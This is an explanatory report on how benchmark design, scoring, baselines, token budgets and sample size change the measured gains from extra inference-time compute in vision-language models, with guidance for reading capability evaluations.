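Models can also learn which answers are common in a benchmark. On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, over half of the counting questions have the answer 2. On CV-Bench, which includes questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions where they are an option, while a bookcase is an option in 42 questions and never the right answer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a related effect, in which models without the images kept some of their scores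 by repeating an answer that happened to be common.

Brown and colleagues measured how much a model could learn from such patterns by training a language model on the text of some of a benchmark's questions and testing it on the others, also without images. Its score rose by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and by 13.1 on CV-Bench. It hardly changed on MMMU, so GPT-4o's success there probably came from general knowledge.

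This is a particular problem when comparing a reasoning model with the model it was built from, because the reasoning model has had extra training. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made with the same templates as VSI-Bench, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them. The first figure alone could therefore overstate how much the model had improved at judging space. After the team removed the most predictable questions, the gains were 17.4 points with the videos and 11.7 without them, so more of the improvement depended on seeing the videos.

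In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models they tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average.

Repeated attempts can help to distinguish questions whose wording gives away the answer from those a model guessed correctly by luck. For Humanity's Sixth Sense, Guo and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra three times on each question without the image or video. It passed 67 of the 522 questions at least once, but only four on all three attempts. For instance, it correctly answered that a rower had passed behind another boat, then changed its answer on the other two attempts.

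Some questions can be answered without the picture. When asked what recent process created a muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, GPT-6 Astra inferred a flash flood or mudflow from the wording alone. When asked on which side of a player a puck passed, it was right once without the picture and wrong on all three attempts with it.

### Gains after filtering

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran a newer and much broader check on 23,250 questions from 18 image benchmarks. Five models from different companies answered each question eight times from the text alone. Their accuracy was 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams. The team removed the 9,465 questions (40.7% of the total) on which average text-only accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions.

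They then removed faulty questions and those that nearly all models could answer with the image, which left 7,262 questions. Only 15.7% of MMMU's questions passed all three filters, compared with 96.0% of those in ZeroBench, a very hard visual benchmark. OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1 had beaten GPT-4o by 9.1 points on MMMU, but this team would probably discard most of the questions behind that figure.

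The filtering barely changed the ranking of 27 models, although their average score fell by 20.3 points. But the gain from extra compute can change even when the ranking doesn't. If reasoning adds 10 points to every model on one set of questions and 2 on another, the models will rank in the same order on both.

Yuan and colleagues also ran five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at three levels of reasoning effort on the filtered questions:

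| Type of question | Low effort | Medium | High | Gain, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 38.9% | 46.0% | 49.1% | +10.2 |
| Expert knowledge | 53.9% | 57.9% | 60.1% | +6.2 |
| Visual logic | 27.2% | 28.0% | 31.2% | +4.0 |
| Spatial understanding | 64.6% | 66.0% | 66.6% | +2.0 |
| Diagrams and reading text | 64.3% | 66.0% | 66.2% | +1.9 |
| Visual perception | 59.2% | 60.0% | 60.7% | +1.5 |
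| Medicine | 42.5% | 44.2% | 43.7% | +1.2 |

Weighting the question types equally gives an overall gain of about 3.9 points. A benchmark with only the first two types would show a gain of 8.2 points, and one with only spatial understanding, diagrams and visual perception would show 1.8.

Perception therefore still gains less after most questions that models can answer from the text are removed. This is strong evidence that such questions don't explain the whole difference. The filter is imperfect, since a question with four options can stay in even if text-only models get it right 45% of the time. The comparison also covers only the filtered set, so it doesn't show how much the removed questions would have changed each gain.

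The models were instructed to reason step by step even at low effort, so these figures measure the gain from additional reasoning, not the gain from reasoning over answering directly. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the quality of visual encoding limits performance on perception. That is plausible, but their results can't show whether the encoding loses visual detail or the model fails to use detail that the encoding preserves.

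## How scoring, baselines and sample size change the measured gain

Two teams can give the same questions to the same model and still report different gains. They may start from different baselines, set different limits on the length of an answer, or treat unfinished answers differently. If the benchmark is small, the difference may also be due to chance.

### Headroom and the share of errors removed

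Qwen3-VL-32B answers 89.2% of A-OKVQA questions correctly without any reasoning, so reasoning could add at most 10.8 points. This maximum possible gain, called the headroom, is smaller if the answer key contains mistakes. If 4% of the key were wrong, a perfect model would score 96%, and the headroom would be 6.8 points.

One way to allow for this is to calculate what share of the errors a method removes:

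share of errors removed = gain ÷ (100 − baseline score)

A 2-point gain from 89% to 91% removes about 18% of the errors, as does a 9-point gain from 50% to 59%. Ahmadpour and colleagues suggest that high baseline scores are one reason for the small gains on MMBench, and comparing the shares of errors removed partly supports this. Self-consistency raised Qwen's score by 4.9 points on their 162 MMBench questions and by 11.4 points on MathVista, but the shares of errors removed were much closer, at 27% and 36%.

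This measure becomes unstable when baseline accuracy is close to 100%. On a 500-question benchmark with a 95% baseline, five lucky answers would remove 20% of the errors, so it is best to report both figures.

Headroom can't fully explain why inference-time compute helps perception less than multi-step reasoning, because the difference remains when baselines are similar. In tests by Sammani and colleagues on MMStar, Qwen3-VL-8B started at 62.1% in fine-grained perception and 61.2% in mathematics. Chain of thought raised perception to 62.5% and mathematics to 81.0%, removing 1% and 51% of the errors respectively. In *Sage-Med*, reasoning and non-reasoning models were also almost level on medical perception, although both groups averaged only about 48%.

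*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* reports even lower scores on one task in its benchmark, BedBench. The task shows two opposite views of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and asks how many blocks there are of each colour. People scored 93.3%, while twelve open models averaged 0.7% without thinking and 1.0% with it.

Much of that headroom should be attainable. A small separate model that read the image tokens got every count right for 65.0% of the objects, compared with 3.0% for Qwen3.5-27B, which received the same tokens.

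But progress can also be hard to see when scores are near zero. An answer on this task is correct only if the count for every colour is right. Without thinking, the models got 32.5% of the individual counts right for colours that were present. If the errors were independent, the models would get all six counts right for a six-colour object only 0.1% of the time (0.325⁶). Raising the accuracy of each count by 10 percentage points would raise that to only 0.6%.

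The individual counts were also poor, so strict scoring isn't the only problem. They were off by an average of 0.80 blocks, while always guessing the average count for each colour would have been off by only 0.69. Thinking added 13.9 points on the easier task of counting how many different colours the same kind of object has. The models could list the colours as they found them, so writing helped with this perception task.

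### What different baselines measure

Studies of inference-time compute use at least four kinds of comparison, and their gains don't mean the same thing.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What the gain includes |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked to answer directly or to reason | The model | The reasoning and any other change in the prompt |
| Separately trained thinking and non-thinking versions | Often the size and the underlying model | The reasoning and the difference in training |
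| One reasoning model at two effort settings | The model and usually the prompt | Only the reasoning beyond the lower setting |
| One reasoning model, with and without its usual thinking | The model | The thinking and any harm from making the model work in an unfamiliar way |

The first comparison comes closest to measuring what reasoning adds to an ordinary model, if the prompts differ only in the request to reason. In BedBench, the thinking condition also includes advice on how to break each task into parts, so some of the 13.9-point gain may come from that advice.

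The second comparison, such as that of the Qwen3-VL pairs in *Sage-Med*, is useful for choosing between two products but can't separate the benefit of extra compute from the effects of training.

Changing the effort setting avoids the training problem, but the baseline already includes some reasoning, which can make the gains on perception and mathematics look more alike than they are. Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of mathematics problems with no reasoning, 70% with 500 tokens and 74% with 5,000. Its gain at 5,000 tokens is 14 points measured from no reasoning, but 4 measured from the 500-token setting. If its score on perception questions rises from 60% to 61% with 500 tokens and then stays there, the perception gain is 1 point from the first baseline and 0 from the second. The gap between the mathematics and perception gains therefore falls from 13 points to 4.

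In *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?*, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose noticeably when the thinking budget went from low to moderate, and larger budgets added progressively less. An evaluation that started at the moderate budget would have missed most of the improvement.

The same thing can happen by accident when a model does hidden reasoning before its "direct" answer. This is unlikely for the open Qwen models that Sammani and colleagues tested, because their direct answers took only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds on average. The team doesn't state the effort setting for GPT-5.2. That model's 30-point gain in mathematics suggests that it did little hidden reasoning in the baseline, but hidden reasoning could still have made some of its other measured gains too low.

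Another baseline is a reasoning model prompted to skip its thinking and go straight to its written solution. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested this by measuring how often at least one of several attempts was right. With enough attempts, the model did at least as well without thinking as with it, and used far fewer tokens. At similar token budgets, it usually did better without thinking.

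That comparison tests whether one long chain is a good use of a given amount of compute, not whether more compute helps. Picking the right answer from several attempts also requires a reliable way to check answers, which perception questions often lack.

### Token limits and unreadable answers

Sammani and colleagues limited each response to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a thinking budget 32 times as large. When a response lacked an answer, they made a second request for it. This helps if the model finished its work but left out the answer, but a model that ran out of tokens halfway through a calculation still has to guess.

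The effect of a token limit is clearest in a study of exam questions by Baxevanakis and Yang (2026), in *Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*. Their benchmark, EXAMS-V, presents multiple-choice questions from school exams as images, with the text and any figures in the same picture. The validation set has 4,651 questions in 11 languages. These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B:

| Method | Accuracy | Questions with no readable answer |
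|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 57.1% | 0% |
| One chain of thought | 69.7% | 16.2% |
| Vote over 8 chains, up to 1,024 tokens each | 77.8% | 18.4% |
| Vote over 8 chains, up to 2,048 tokens each | 81.5% | 2.7% |
| Vote over 16 chains, up to 2,048 tokens each | 81.6% | 1.9% |

Doubling the token limit produced 171 more correct answers, a gain of 3.7 points, while doubling the number of chains produced seven more, or 0.15 points. The reasoning in many chains was sensible but reached the token limit before giving an answer. Adding chains did little to fix this, since a question that needs 1,500 tokens will usually exceed a limit of 1,024 on every attempt.

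The limit also affected some languages much more than others. The larger limit added 17.3 points on the English questions and 8.5 on the Chinese ones, but only 1 to 3 on most others and none on the French ones. A researcher who used only the smaller limit could easily have concluded that the model reasons badly in English.

The size of the overall effect is uncertain. In a pilot with 200 questions, the larger limit cut the share of unreadable answers by 15.5 points and raised accuracy by about 15 points, as expected if the model could solve most of the questions it had failed to finish. On the full set, the share of unreadable answers fell by a similar amount, but accuracy rose by only 3.7 points. Baxevanakis and Yang don't explain the difference, which may come from how the full run treated unfinished answers.

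Problems of this kind bias the comparison against reasoning, because the direct-answer baseline had to produce a single letter and so always gave a readable answer, while the reasoning condition sometimes didn't. In an extreme case, reasoning can appear to do harm. With the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, voting lowered accuracy on the English questions from 36.3% to 30.0%, which the study attributes to disagreement among the chains and to missing answers. In one analysis of that model's responses, 34% of the English questions got no readable answer from any of the eight chains.

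Baxevanakis and Yang found two simple remedies for unreadable answers. In the pilot, a standard closing instruction about how to state the answer cut their share from about 9% to under 2%. For questions that still had no readable answer, they added "Answer:" or a similar cue after the reasoning and allowed the model to produce only a letter from A to E. Both models they tested belong to the Qwen family, so other models may need different remedies.

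### The large losses from self-refinement

A similar problem might explain the largest losses that Sammani and colleagues report, those of the three Qwen2.5-VL models on RealWorldQA after self-refinement. The table compares the change from direct answers on RealWorldQA with the change on MMStar, for three methods:

| Model | RealWorldQA, chain of thought | RealWorldQA, self-aggregation | RealWorldQA, self-refinement | MMStar, chain of thought | MMStar, self-aggregation | MMStar, self-refinement |
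|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −4.3 | −8.8 | −22.2 | +0.9 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −4.4 | −10.5 | −21.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −2.1 | −6.5 | −20.0 | −0.1 | +1.8 | +0.2 |

MMStar has only multiple-choice questions, while RealWorldQA also has some that call for a word, a number or a short phrase. None of the team's other four main benchmarks has such questions. If the correct answer is "left" and the model replies "The cyclist is on the left side of the road", a scoring program that requires an exact match will mark the reply wrong.

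The prompts make this plausible. With chain of thought, the model receives an instruction to answer with a single word, number or short phrase. The published prompts for self-refinement and self-aggregation, the two methods with the largest losses, call for a final answer but don't specify its form, although the usual short-answer instruction may have followed them.

The three models also scored almost the same after self-refinement, between 48.0% and 49.9%, although one has about ten times as many parameters as another. A shared scoring problem could explain this. It could also explain why the 72B model partly recovered under the 300-token limit, since cutting off a response triggers the second request, which does ask for a short answer.

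However, the four Qwen3-VL models lost only 0.9 to 5.9 points with the same self-refinement prompt, so the prompt alone can't be responsible. The two benchmarks also differ in content, and MMStar's average includes mathematics and logic, which can offset losses in perception. But the largest loss for any Qwen2.5-VL model in MMStar's two main perception categories was 7.9 points, far less than 20.

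Format could therefore explain part of the loss, but the published results can't confirm it. Scoring RealWorldQA's multiple-choice and open-ended questions separately would largely settle this, as would having people regrade the saved answers. The evidence is stronger for the lack of a gain on perception than for the size of the loss, because chain of thought also failed to raise the Qwen models' average scores in MMStar's two main perception categories, where every answer is a letter.

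### Comparing answers to the same questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions directly and then again with a chain of thought. The gain in accuracy depends only on how many answers change from wrong to right (b) and how many change from right to wrong (c).

McNemar's test uses these two numbers. If reasoning had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and b and c should be similar. The test calculates

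(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

and treats the difference as statistically significant if the result is above 3.84. When there is no real effect, this happens about 5% of the time.

Baxevanakis and Yang compared voting with a search that scores each step of the reasoning and uses more than eight times the compute. The search corrected 233 of the vote's wrong answers but got 250 wrong that the vote had right. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 17² ÷ 483, or 0.6, so there is no good evidence that either method is more accurate.

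Paired comparisons like this need fewer questions because they remove much of the variation in difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them whenever two models answer the same questions, since even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, studied 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that a formula that ignored the pairing typically required 2.15 times as many questions.

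### How many questions a study needs

Let d be the share of questions on which correctness changes in either direction, and g the true gain, both as fractions. The number of questions needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) ÷ g²

The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (80% power). If extra compute changes the correctness of 15% of answers and the gain is 3 points, 9% of the answers become right and 6% become wrong. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.15 − 0.0009) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,300 questions.

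RealWorldQA has only 765 questions. With the same 15%, it can reliably detect a gain or loss of about 3.9 points. The answer depends heavily on how many results change:

| Answers that change | Questions needed to detect 3 points | Smallest change that 765 questions reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 860 | 3.2 points |
| 15% | about 1,300 | 3.9 points |
| 25% | about 2,170 | 5.0 points |

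A study would need nearly 12,000 questions to detect a 1-point gain when 15% of answers change, so small pilots can be misleading. In the 200-question pilot by Baxevanakis and Yang, going from 8 chains to 16 seemed to add 2 points, but the gain almost disappeared on the full set.

Comparing two gains takes more questions than measuring one, because chance affects both results. If a perception benchmark and a mathematics benchmark each have 765 questions and 15% of answers change, the two gains have to differ by about 5.5 points for a study to detect the difference reliably. The 14.4-point difference between the average gains from chain of thought on WeMath and RealWorldQA is well above this, but many differences between individual categories are not.

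Evaluators can also reduce the effect of chance by running each question several times and averaging the scores. In an example by Miller, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference on a 198-question benchmark from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many model pairs and found that variation between repeated answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Unlike voting, averaging makes the estimate of a method's accuracy more precise without changing the method.

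Repeated runs can't make up for having too few different questions. Questions that share an image or passage also provide less information than questions about different ones, because a model that misunderstands the source is likely to get several of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the margin of error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. *PerceptionComp* has about four questions per video, so it probably has a milder version of the same problem.

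### Agreement across related models

Sammani and colleagues tested 13 open models on RealWorldQA, and 12 did worse with chain of thought. Seven of those 12 lost more than 3.6 points, a drop that would be statistically significant even if 25% of answers had changed. The other five losses and the thirteenth model's gain could each be due to chance.

The agreement between models adds evidence beyond any single model's result. If chain of thought had no real effect, each model would be about as likely to improve as to get worse, and the probability that at least 12 of 13 independent models would get worse would be 14 in 8,192, or about 0.2%.

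But the models come from only four series, so they aren't independent. Counting each series as a single trial gives four losses out of four, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The strength of the evidence is between these two calculations.

All 13 models also answered the same 765 RealWorldQA questions. Wang found that similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so if RealWorldQA happens to include many where reasoning leads to wrong answers, most of the models will do worse with reasoning. Testing another Qwen model on RealWorldQA would therefore add less evidence than testing a model from a different developer on new images.

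## How to design and read capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, and developers, governments and buyers use the results to decide whether and how to use the model. Evaluators can rarely tell from a single accuracy figure whether the model misread an image or reasoned badly about it, but they can separate these failures by changing one part of the test at a time.

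### A two-by-two test

The simplest design has four conditions. The model sees the image in all of them, with or without a correct written description of it, and answers either directly or with extended thinking. If users can't turn a model's thinking off, its lowest effort setting has to be used in place of the direct answer.

The scores in this table are invented. They show how one model might do on three sets of questions.

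| Invented scores | Image, direct | Image, thinking | Image and description, direct | Image and description, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading dials | 55% | 57% | 97% | 98% |
| Geometry problems | 40% | 55% | 50% | 90% |
| Rule-finding puzzles | 20% | 24% | 23% | 30% |

On the dials, thinking adds at most 2 points, while a correct description of the image adds more than 40. Nearly all the failures there come from misreading the image, so a closer view would probably help more than a longer chain of thought. On the puzzles, the model still gets 70% wrong with both a correct description and time to think, so most of its failures there are in reasoning.

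The geometry problems involve both perception and reasoning. Thinking adds 15 points with the image alone but 40 points with the description, because the model can do much more with the right lengths and angles. The description removes 35 of the 45 points of error that remain after thinking with the image alone. This suggests that most of those errors come from misreading the image rather than from poor geometry skills, which a reader couldn't tell from the first two columns.

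*Lost in Perception* comes close to a real version of the two thinking conditions. Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, gave five models physics and geometry problems and asked for a chain of thought every time. The models received the question with no image, with the image, with a caption that they had written themselves, or with a correct caption written by a person. The captions replaced the image. These are the averages for the five models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B:

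| Benchmark | Image | Human caption | Model's caption | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 46.9% | 73.2% | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| OlympiadBench, geometry | 32.1% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 28.9% |
| PhysReason | 28.7% | 39.0% | 34.0% | 28.6% |
| PhysUniBench | 35.4% | 37.4% | 38.6% | 33.9% |
| SeePhys | 26.9% | 31.6% | 25.0% | 22.9% |

On the school problems in Geometry3K, models scored 26.3 points higher with the human caption than with the image, so misread figures were a large part of the difficulty. On OlympiadBench's competition problems, the gain was 0.3 points, which suggests that the models mostly couldn't do the mathematics. Although both benchmarks test geometry, better vision would substantially raise scores only on Geometry3K.

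The team also reports a recovery rate, the share of problems a model got wrong with the image but solved with the human caption. In physics it was 61% for Gemini and between 7% and 19% for the other four models. Gemini was apparently able to solve many of the problems it had misread.

Recovery rates can mislead, though. In geometry, Gemini recovered 54% of its failures, yet its score rose only from 65.0% to 67.0%. Those recoveries alone would have added about 19 points, so Gemini must have lost roughly 17 points on problems it had solved with the image. The captions may have left out useful details, and some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway. Keeping the image alongside the caption can reduce the loss of detail, and running the image-only condition twice shows how many answers change by chance.

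The same caution applies to the finding that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, when given the images, failed on 46.1% of the PhysUniBench problems it had solved without them. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute such failures to misread diagrams. But the model's average score across the three physics benchmarks was 3.0 points higher with images than without, so the images helped more often than they hurt.

### What a description gives away

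A description can include part of the reasoning. For the bakery chart, "sales were 40, 60, 50 and 75 thousand dollars" gives only the readings. "Sales were 100 thousand dollars in the first half and 125 thousand in the second" gives the results of two additions the model would otherwise have to do. If the score then rises, the evaluator may blame the model's vision for errors that were partly arithmetic.

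Jaiswal and colleagues count recognising the principle a diagram illustrates as part of perception. By this standard, a complete caption could tell the model that a problem is about conservation of energy, and working that out is the hardest step for many students. Some of the gain from the human captions may therefore come from help with reasoning.

Even a plain list of readings helps the model choose what matters if its writer has seen the question. When the question is about a cyclist's vest, that writer will describe the cyclist and ignore the other forty people in the street. A writer who hasn't seen the question can't help in this way, but may leave out the vest. Describing each picture separately, as Wang and colleagues did in the ARC study, works for small grids but not for a busy photograph.

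To check for this, the evaluator can write several descriptions, the first listing only the objects, the next adding measurements and the last adding relations between the objects. A sharp rise in the model's score at one stage shows which information it lacked. The evaluator can also give the description to a weak text-only model and ask for a direct answer. If the weak model does well, the description probably already contains most of the reasoning.

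If a question tests only perception, a correct description has to contain the answer. A score near 100% on such questions when the model is given the descriptions shows only that it can find the answers in text and that the questions required little else.

### Matched questions

Evaluators can avoid descriptions by writing sets of questions that differ in one respect. To vary only the visual difficulty, they could ask the same question about the bakery's growth with three versions of the chart, one with values printed on the bars, one with only gridlines and one with neither. The arithmetic stays the same, so differences in the score come from reading the chart.

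To vary only the number of steps, evaluators could keep the same chart and ask first for the growth rate, then for what sales would be two half-years later if that rate continued. The second answer is 125 × 1.25², or about 195 thousand dollars. The second question needs more arithmetic than the first but the same four readings from the chart. Keeping the readings the same matters because longer questions often need more of them, and a model may do worse on those questions only because it had more chances to misread something.

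If inference-time compute helps perception less than multi-step reasoning, its benefit should grow as questions require more steps and change little as the image gets harder to read. Few benchmarks vary one of these while holding the other fixed. *VisRes Bench*, which has more than 19,000 controlled images, comes fairly close for visual difficulty. Its first level varies blur, texture, rotation and how much of the picture is hidden. The second level requires finding a rule about one attribute, such as colour or number, and the third combines several attributes. Comparing the levels doesn't isolate the effect of more steps, because the kind of question changes too.

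Input length is a poor measure of how many steps a task requires. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a modest drop for at least fifteen times as much material. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the relevant parts of each video, and found that the length of those parts had no clear effect on accuracy. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more basic steps, so evaluators have to count the steps directly.

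### Separate curves for text, samples and views

A model can use inference-time compute for longer reasoning, more samples or new views of the image. An evaluation that combines them into one total can't show which helped. It is better to draw a separate curve for each, raising one while holding the others constant.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much inference compute can affect benchmark results. They gave six models from 2025 and early 2026 far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total token budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it.

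| Benchmark | Gain from a larger budget | Gain from ten runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | +11.7 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | +0.3 | +28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +0.3 | +2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 | +6.3 |

HealthBench scores hardly change with extra compute in the first column, but they show the largest gain in the second. The two figures aren't on the same scale, because the first uses partial credit and the second counts each run as a success or a failure. The second column also assumes a perfect checker. The FrontierMath results come from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

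Evaluations should report both the gain a system achieves by itself and the gain it would achieve if the best of its samples were always chosen. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, reports both. Taking a majority vote over three runs changed GPT-5.6 Terra's score by 0.5 points, while using the reference answer to pick the best run raised it by 4.5 points.

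Raising the reasoning effort lowered the same model's score by 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error. Because the higher setting used only 12% more tokens, this result is weak evidence about the effect of a large increase. The horizontal axis of a compute curve should show tokens used rather than effort settings, because a higher setting may increase token use only slightly.

To measure the effect of new views, evaluators need to separate tools that transform the image from those that look up outside knowledge. Otherwise a gain from "tools" on a photograph of a building could come from a web search. Flecto's *Agentic-MME* (2026) describes a benchmark of 418 tasks that makes this separation, using more than 2,000 checkpoints to track the model's steps. Evaluators should also keep the limit on reasoning text fixed as the number of views rises, since models tend to write more when they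 have more to look at.

### What evaluators say about budgets

AISI has been the most explicit about the risk of testing with too little compute. In March 2026 it published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking abilities. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, but notes that the results may not apply outside cybersecurity.

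A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, recommends reporting a curve instead of a single score. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled human would need. For leading models on short cyber tasks, the horizon at 80% reliability was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger token budget also made progress over the previous year look about 60% faster. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define the smallest informative one by checking whether the model has stopped solving harder tasks.

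The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. The same post reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks because they started from the largest budgets in common use, about 7 million and 16 million tokens.

METR (2026) takes a similar view but sees less need for a curve when scores level off early. In that case, one score at a reasonable budget is enough. McFadyen and colleagues offer a test for levelling off. They take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a gain per tenfold increase:

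slope at the limit = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

They treat a slope below 1 point per tenfold increase in inference compute as nearly flat. That is about 0.3 points per doubling, so a gain of 0.2 points from the last doubling counts as nearly flat, but a gain of 0.5 does not. For its own published estimates, METR checks whether each model had enough tokens (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

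The leading laboratories have been less consistent in reporting how much compute they allow. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources, including benchmark papers, leaderboards and laboratories' own reports, and found that 69% gave no token limit and 93% gave no turn limit. For TerminalBench, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview gave a limit of 1 million tokens per task, while OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 and Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gave none. This is starting to change. METR points to a 2026 announcement in which OpenAI plotted a model's chance of solving a discrete geometry problem against the compute it used.

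Evaluators report some results by type of task, but grouping results by field or difficulty can't show whether a model failed to see something or failed to reason about it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* groups results by area of risk, such as cybersecurity and chemistry and biology, and divides cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty. McFadyen and colleagues compare benchmarks from several fields, though none is mainly about images. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose describing AI systems in relation to human cognitive abilities, which is closer to what is needed.

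### Consequences for safety and forecasting

If reasoning limits a capability, a test with a small compute budget can make a model look safer than it is, because someone with more money than the evaluator could get results that never appeared in the test. The danger is greatest when the model can check its own work, such as by trying an exploit and seeing whether it runs. AISI finds that extra compute helps most on these tasks.

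If vision limits a capability, a forecast based on mathematics or programming can be much too high. In 2025, METR estimated that time horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. One of the two benchmarks it used, OSWorld, relies on screenshots. According to Epoch AI, people completed about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of under two minutes, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

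Poor vision can't be the whole explanation, because horizons were about as short on WebArena, where the model can read the structure of a web page as text. METR suggests that poor tools may be partly responsible. It also found that computer use was roughly two years behind the other skills but improving about as fast. These figures are now old, but they show why a forecaster should measure the level and the trend separately for each kind of task. Even if more thinking barely raises a model's score, its successor may do far better.

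Tools for enlarging or measuring laboratory images can correct a model's first misreading, so a low score without them doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. To conclude that the capability is absent, the evaluator would have to provide the tools and show that the score had stopped rising with more text, samples and views. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to that model and those tools.

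How evaluators should count repeated attempts also depends on the danger. If an attacker can easily tell which attempt worked, one success in ten may be enough, so the evaluator should report how often at least one attempt succeeds. A technician who acts on a model's reading of a laboratory image may have no easy way to tell whether the reading is correct, which is why Artificial Analysis requires three correct runs out of three in its tests on scientific images.

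### The Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark

Google DeepMind released the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark (MKA) in November 2026 to test how agents handle visually complex work (Doshi and Caine, 2026, *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark*). Its 200 tasks come from ten fields, including construction, healthcare and finance. Each would take an experienced professional three to eight hours, according to Rijo (2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark*). The agent receives an average of seven files per task, such as floor plans, CT scans and spreadsheets, and usually has to produce a finished document.

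In Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), models can run code, search the web and view images for up to 250 turns. An OpenAI model then grades the result against about 70 criteria per task, giving factual accuracy 75% of the weight and visual design 25%. On the harder criteria, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57%, Gemini 4 Carbon 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 53%. Google's researchers describe the top three as statistically indistinguishable on their headline measure.

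Differences in cost were much larger. Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $31.97 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored within 10 points of it, cost $1.11. The models differ in ability and in price per token, so this comparison doesn't measure what extra compute adds. That would require running the same model at several budgets.

Artificial Analysis breaks the scores down by industry and by type of output file. Neither breakdown shows whether an agent that gave the wrong floor area misread the plan or miscalculated. It could help to mark each of the about 14,000 criteria as mainly a test of reading, reasoning or layout. Google could also rerun some tasks with correct transcriptions of the drawings and scans, as in the two-by-two test. Doing this for every task would be expensive, because a single full run of Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $6,400.

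A good reason to keep the score combined is that real work mixes seeing and reasoning, and an employer wants to know whether the report will be right. *AgentVista* makes this case with the example of an agent that repairs a device by matching a photograph of its wiring to a diagram and checking the solution in online documentation. Such an agent may notice a misreading when a later step fails, and look again. A test that supplies a perfect description of the image would not measure this ability, and separate scores for seeing and reasoning could miss it too.

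For an architect's office choosing among current models, MKA's construction score is probably more useful than separate scores on charts and algebra. But a combined score like this is a good guide only while the work, tools and budget stay similar. Even if the separate scores are worse at predicting today's results, the office needs them to judge whether paying for more thinking would help, and a forecaster needs them to judge which tasks will improve when the next model reads drawings better.

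### Questions to ask of a published gain

- Was the baseline a direct answer, a shorter chain of thought or a different model?
- How many tokens, samples and new views did each condition use, and was the score still rising at the limit?
- How did the system choose its final answer, and would that method work without the answer key?
- How many responses ran out of tokens or contained no readable answer?
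- How much of the gain remains on questions that the model can't answer without the image?
- Which types of question improved, and which got worse?
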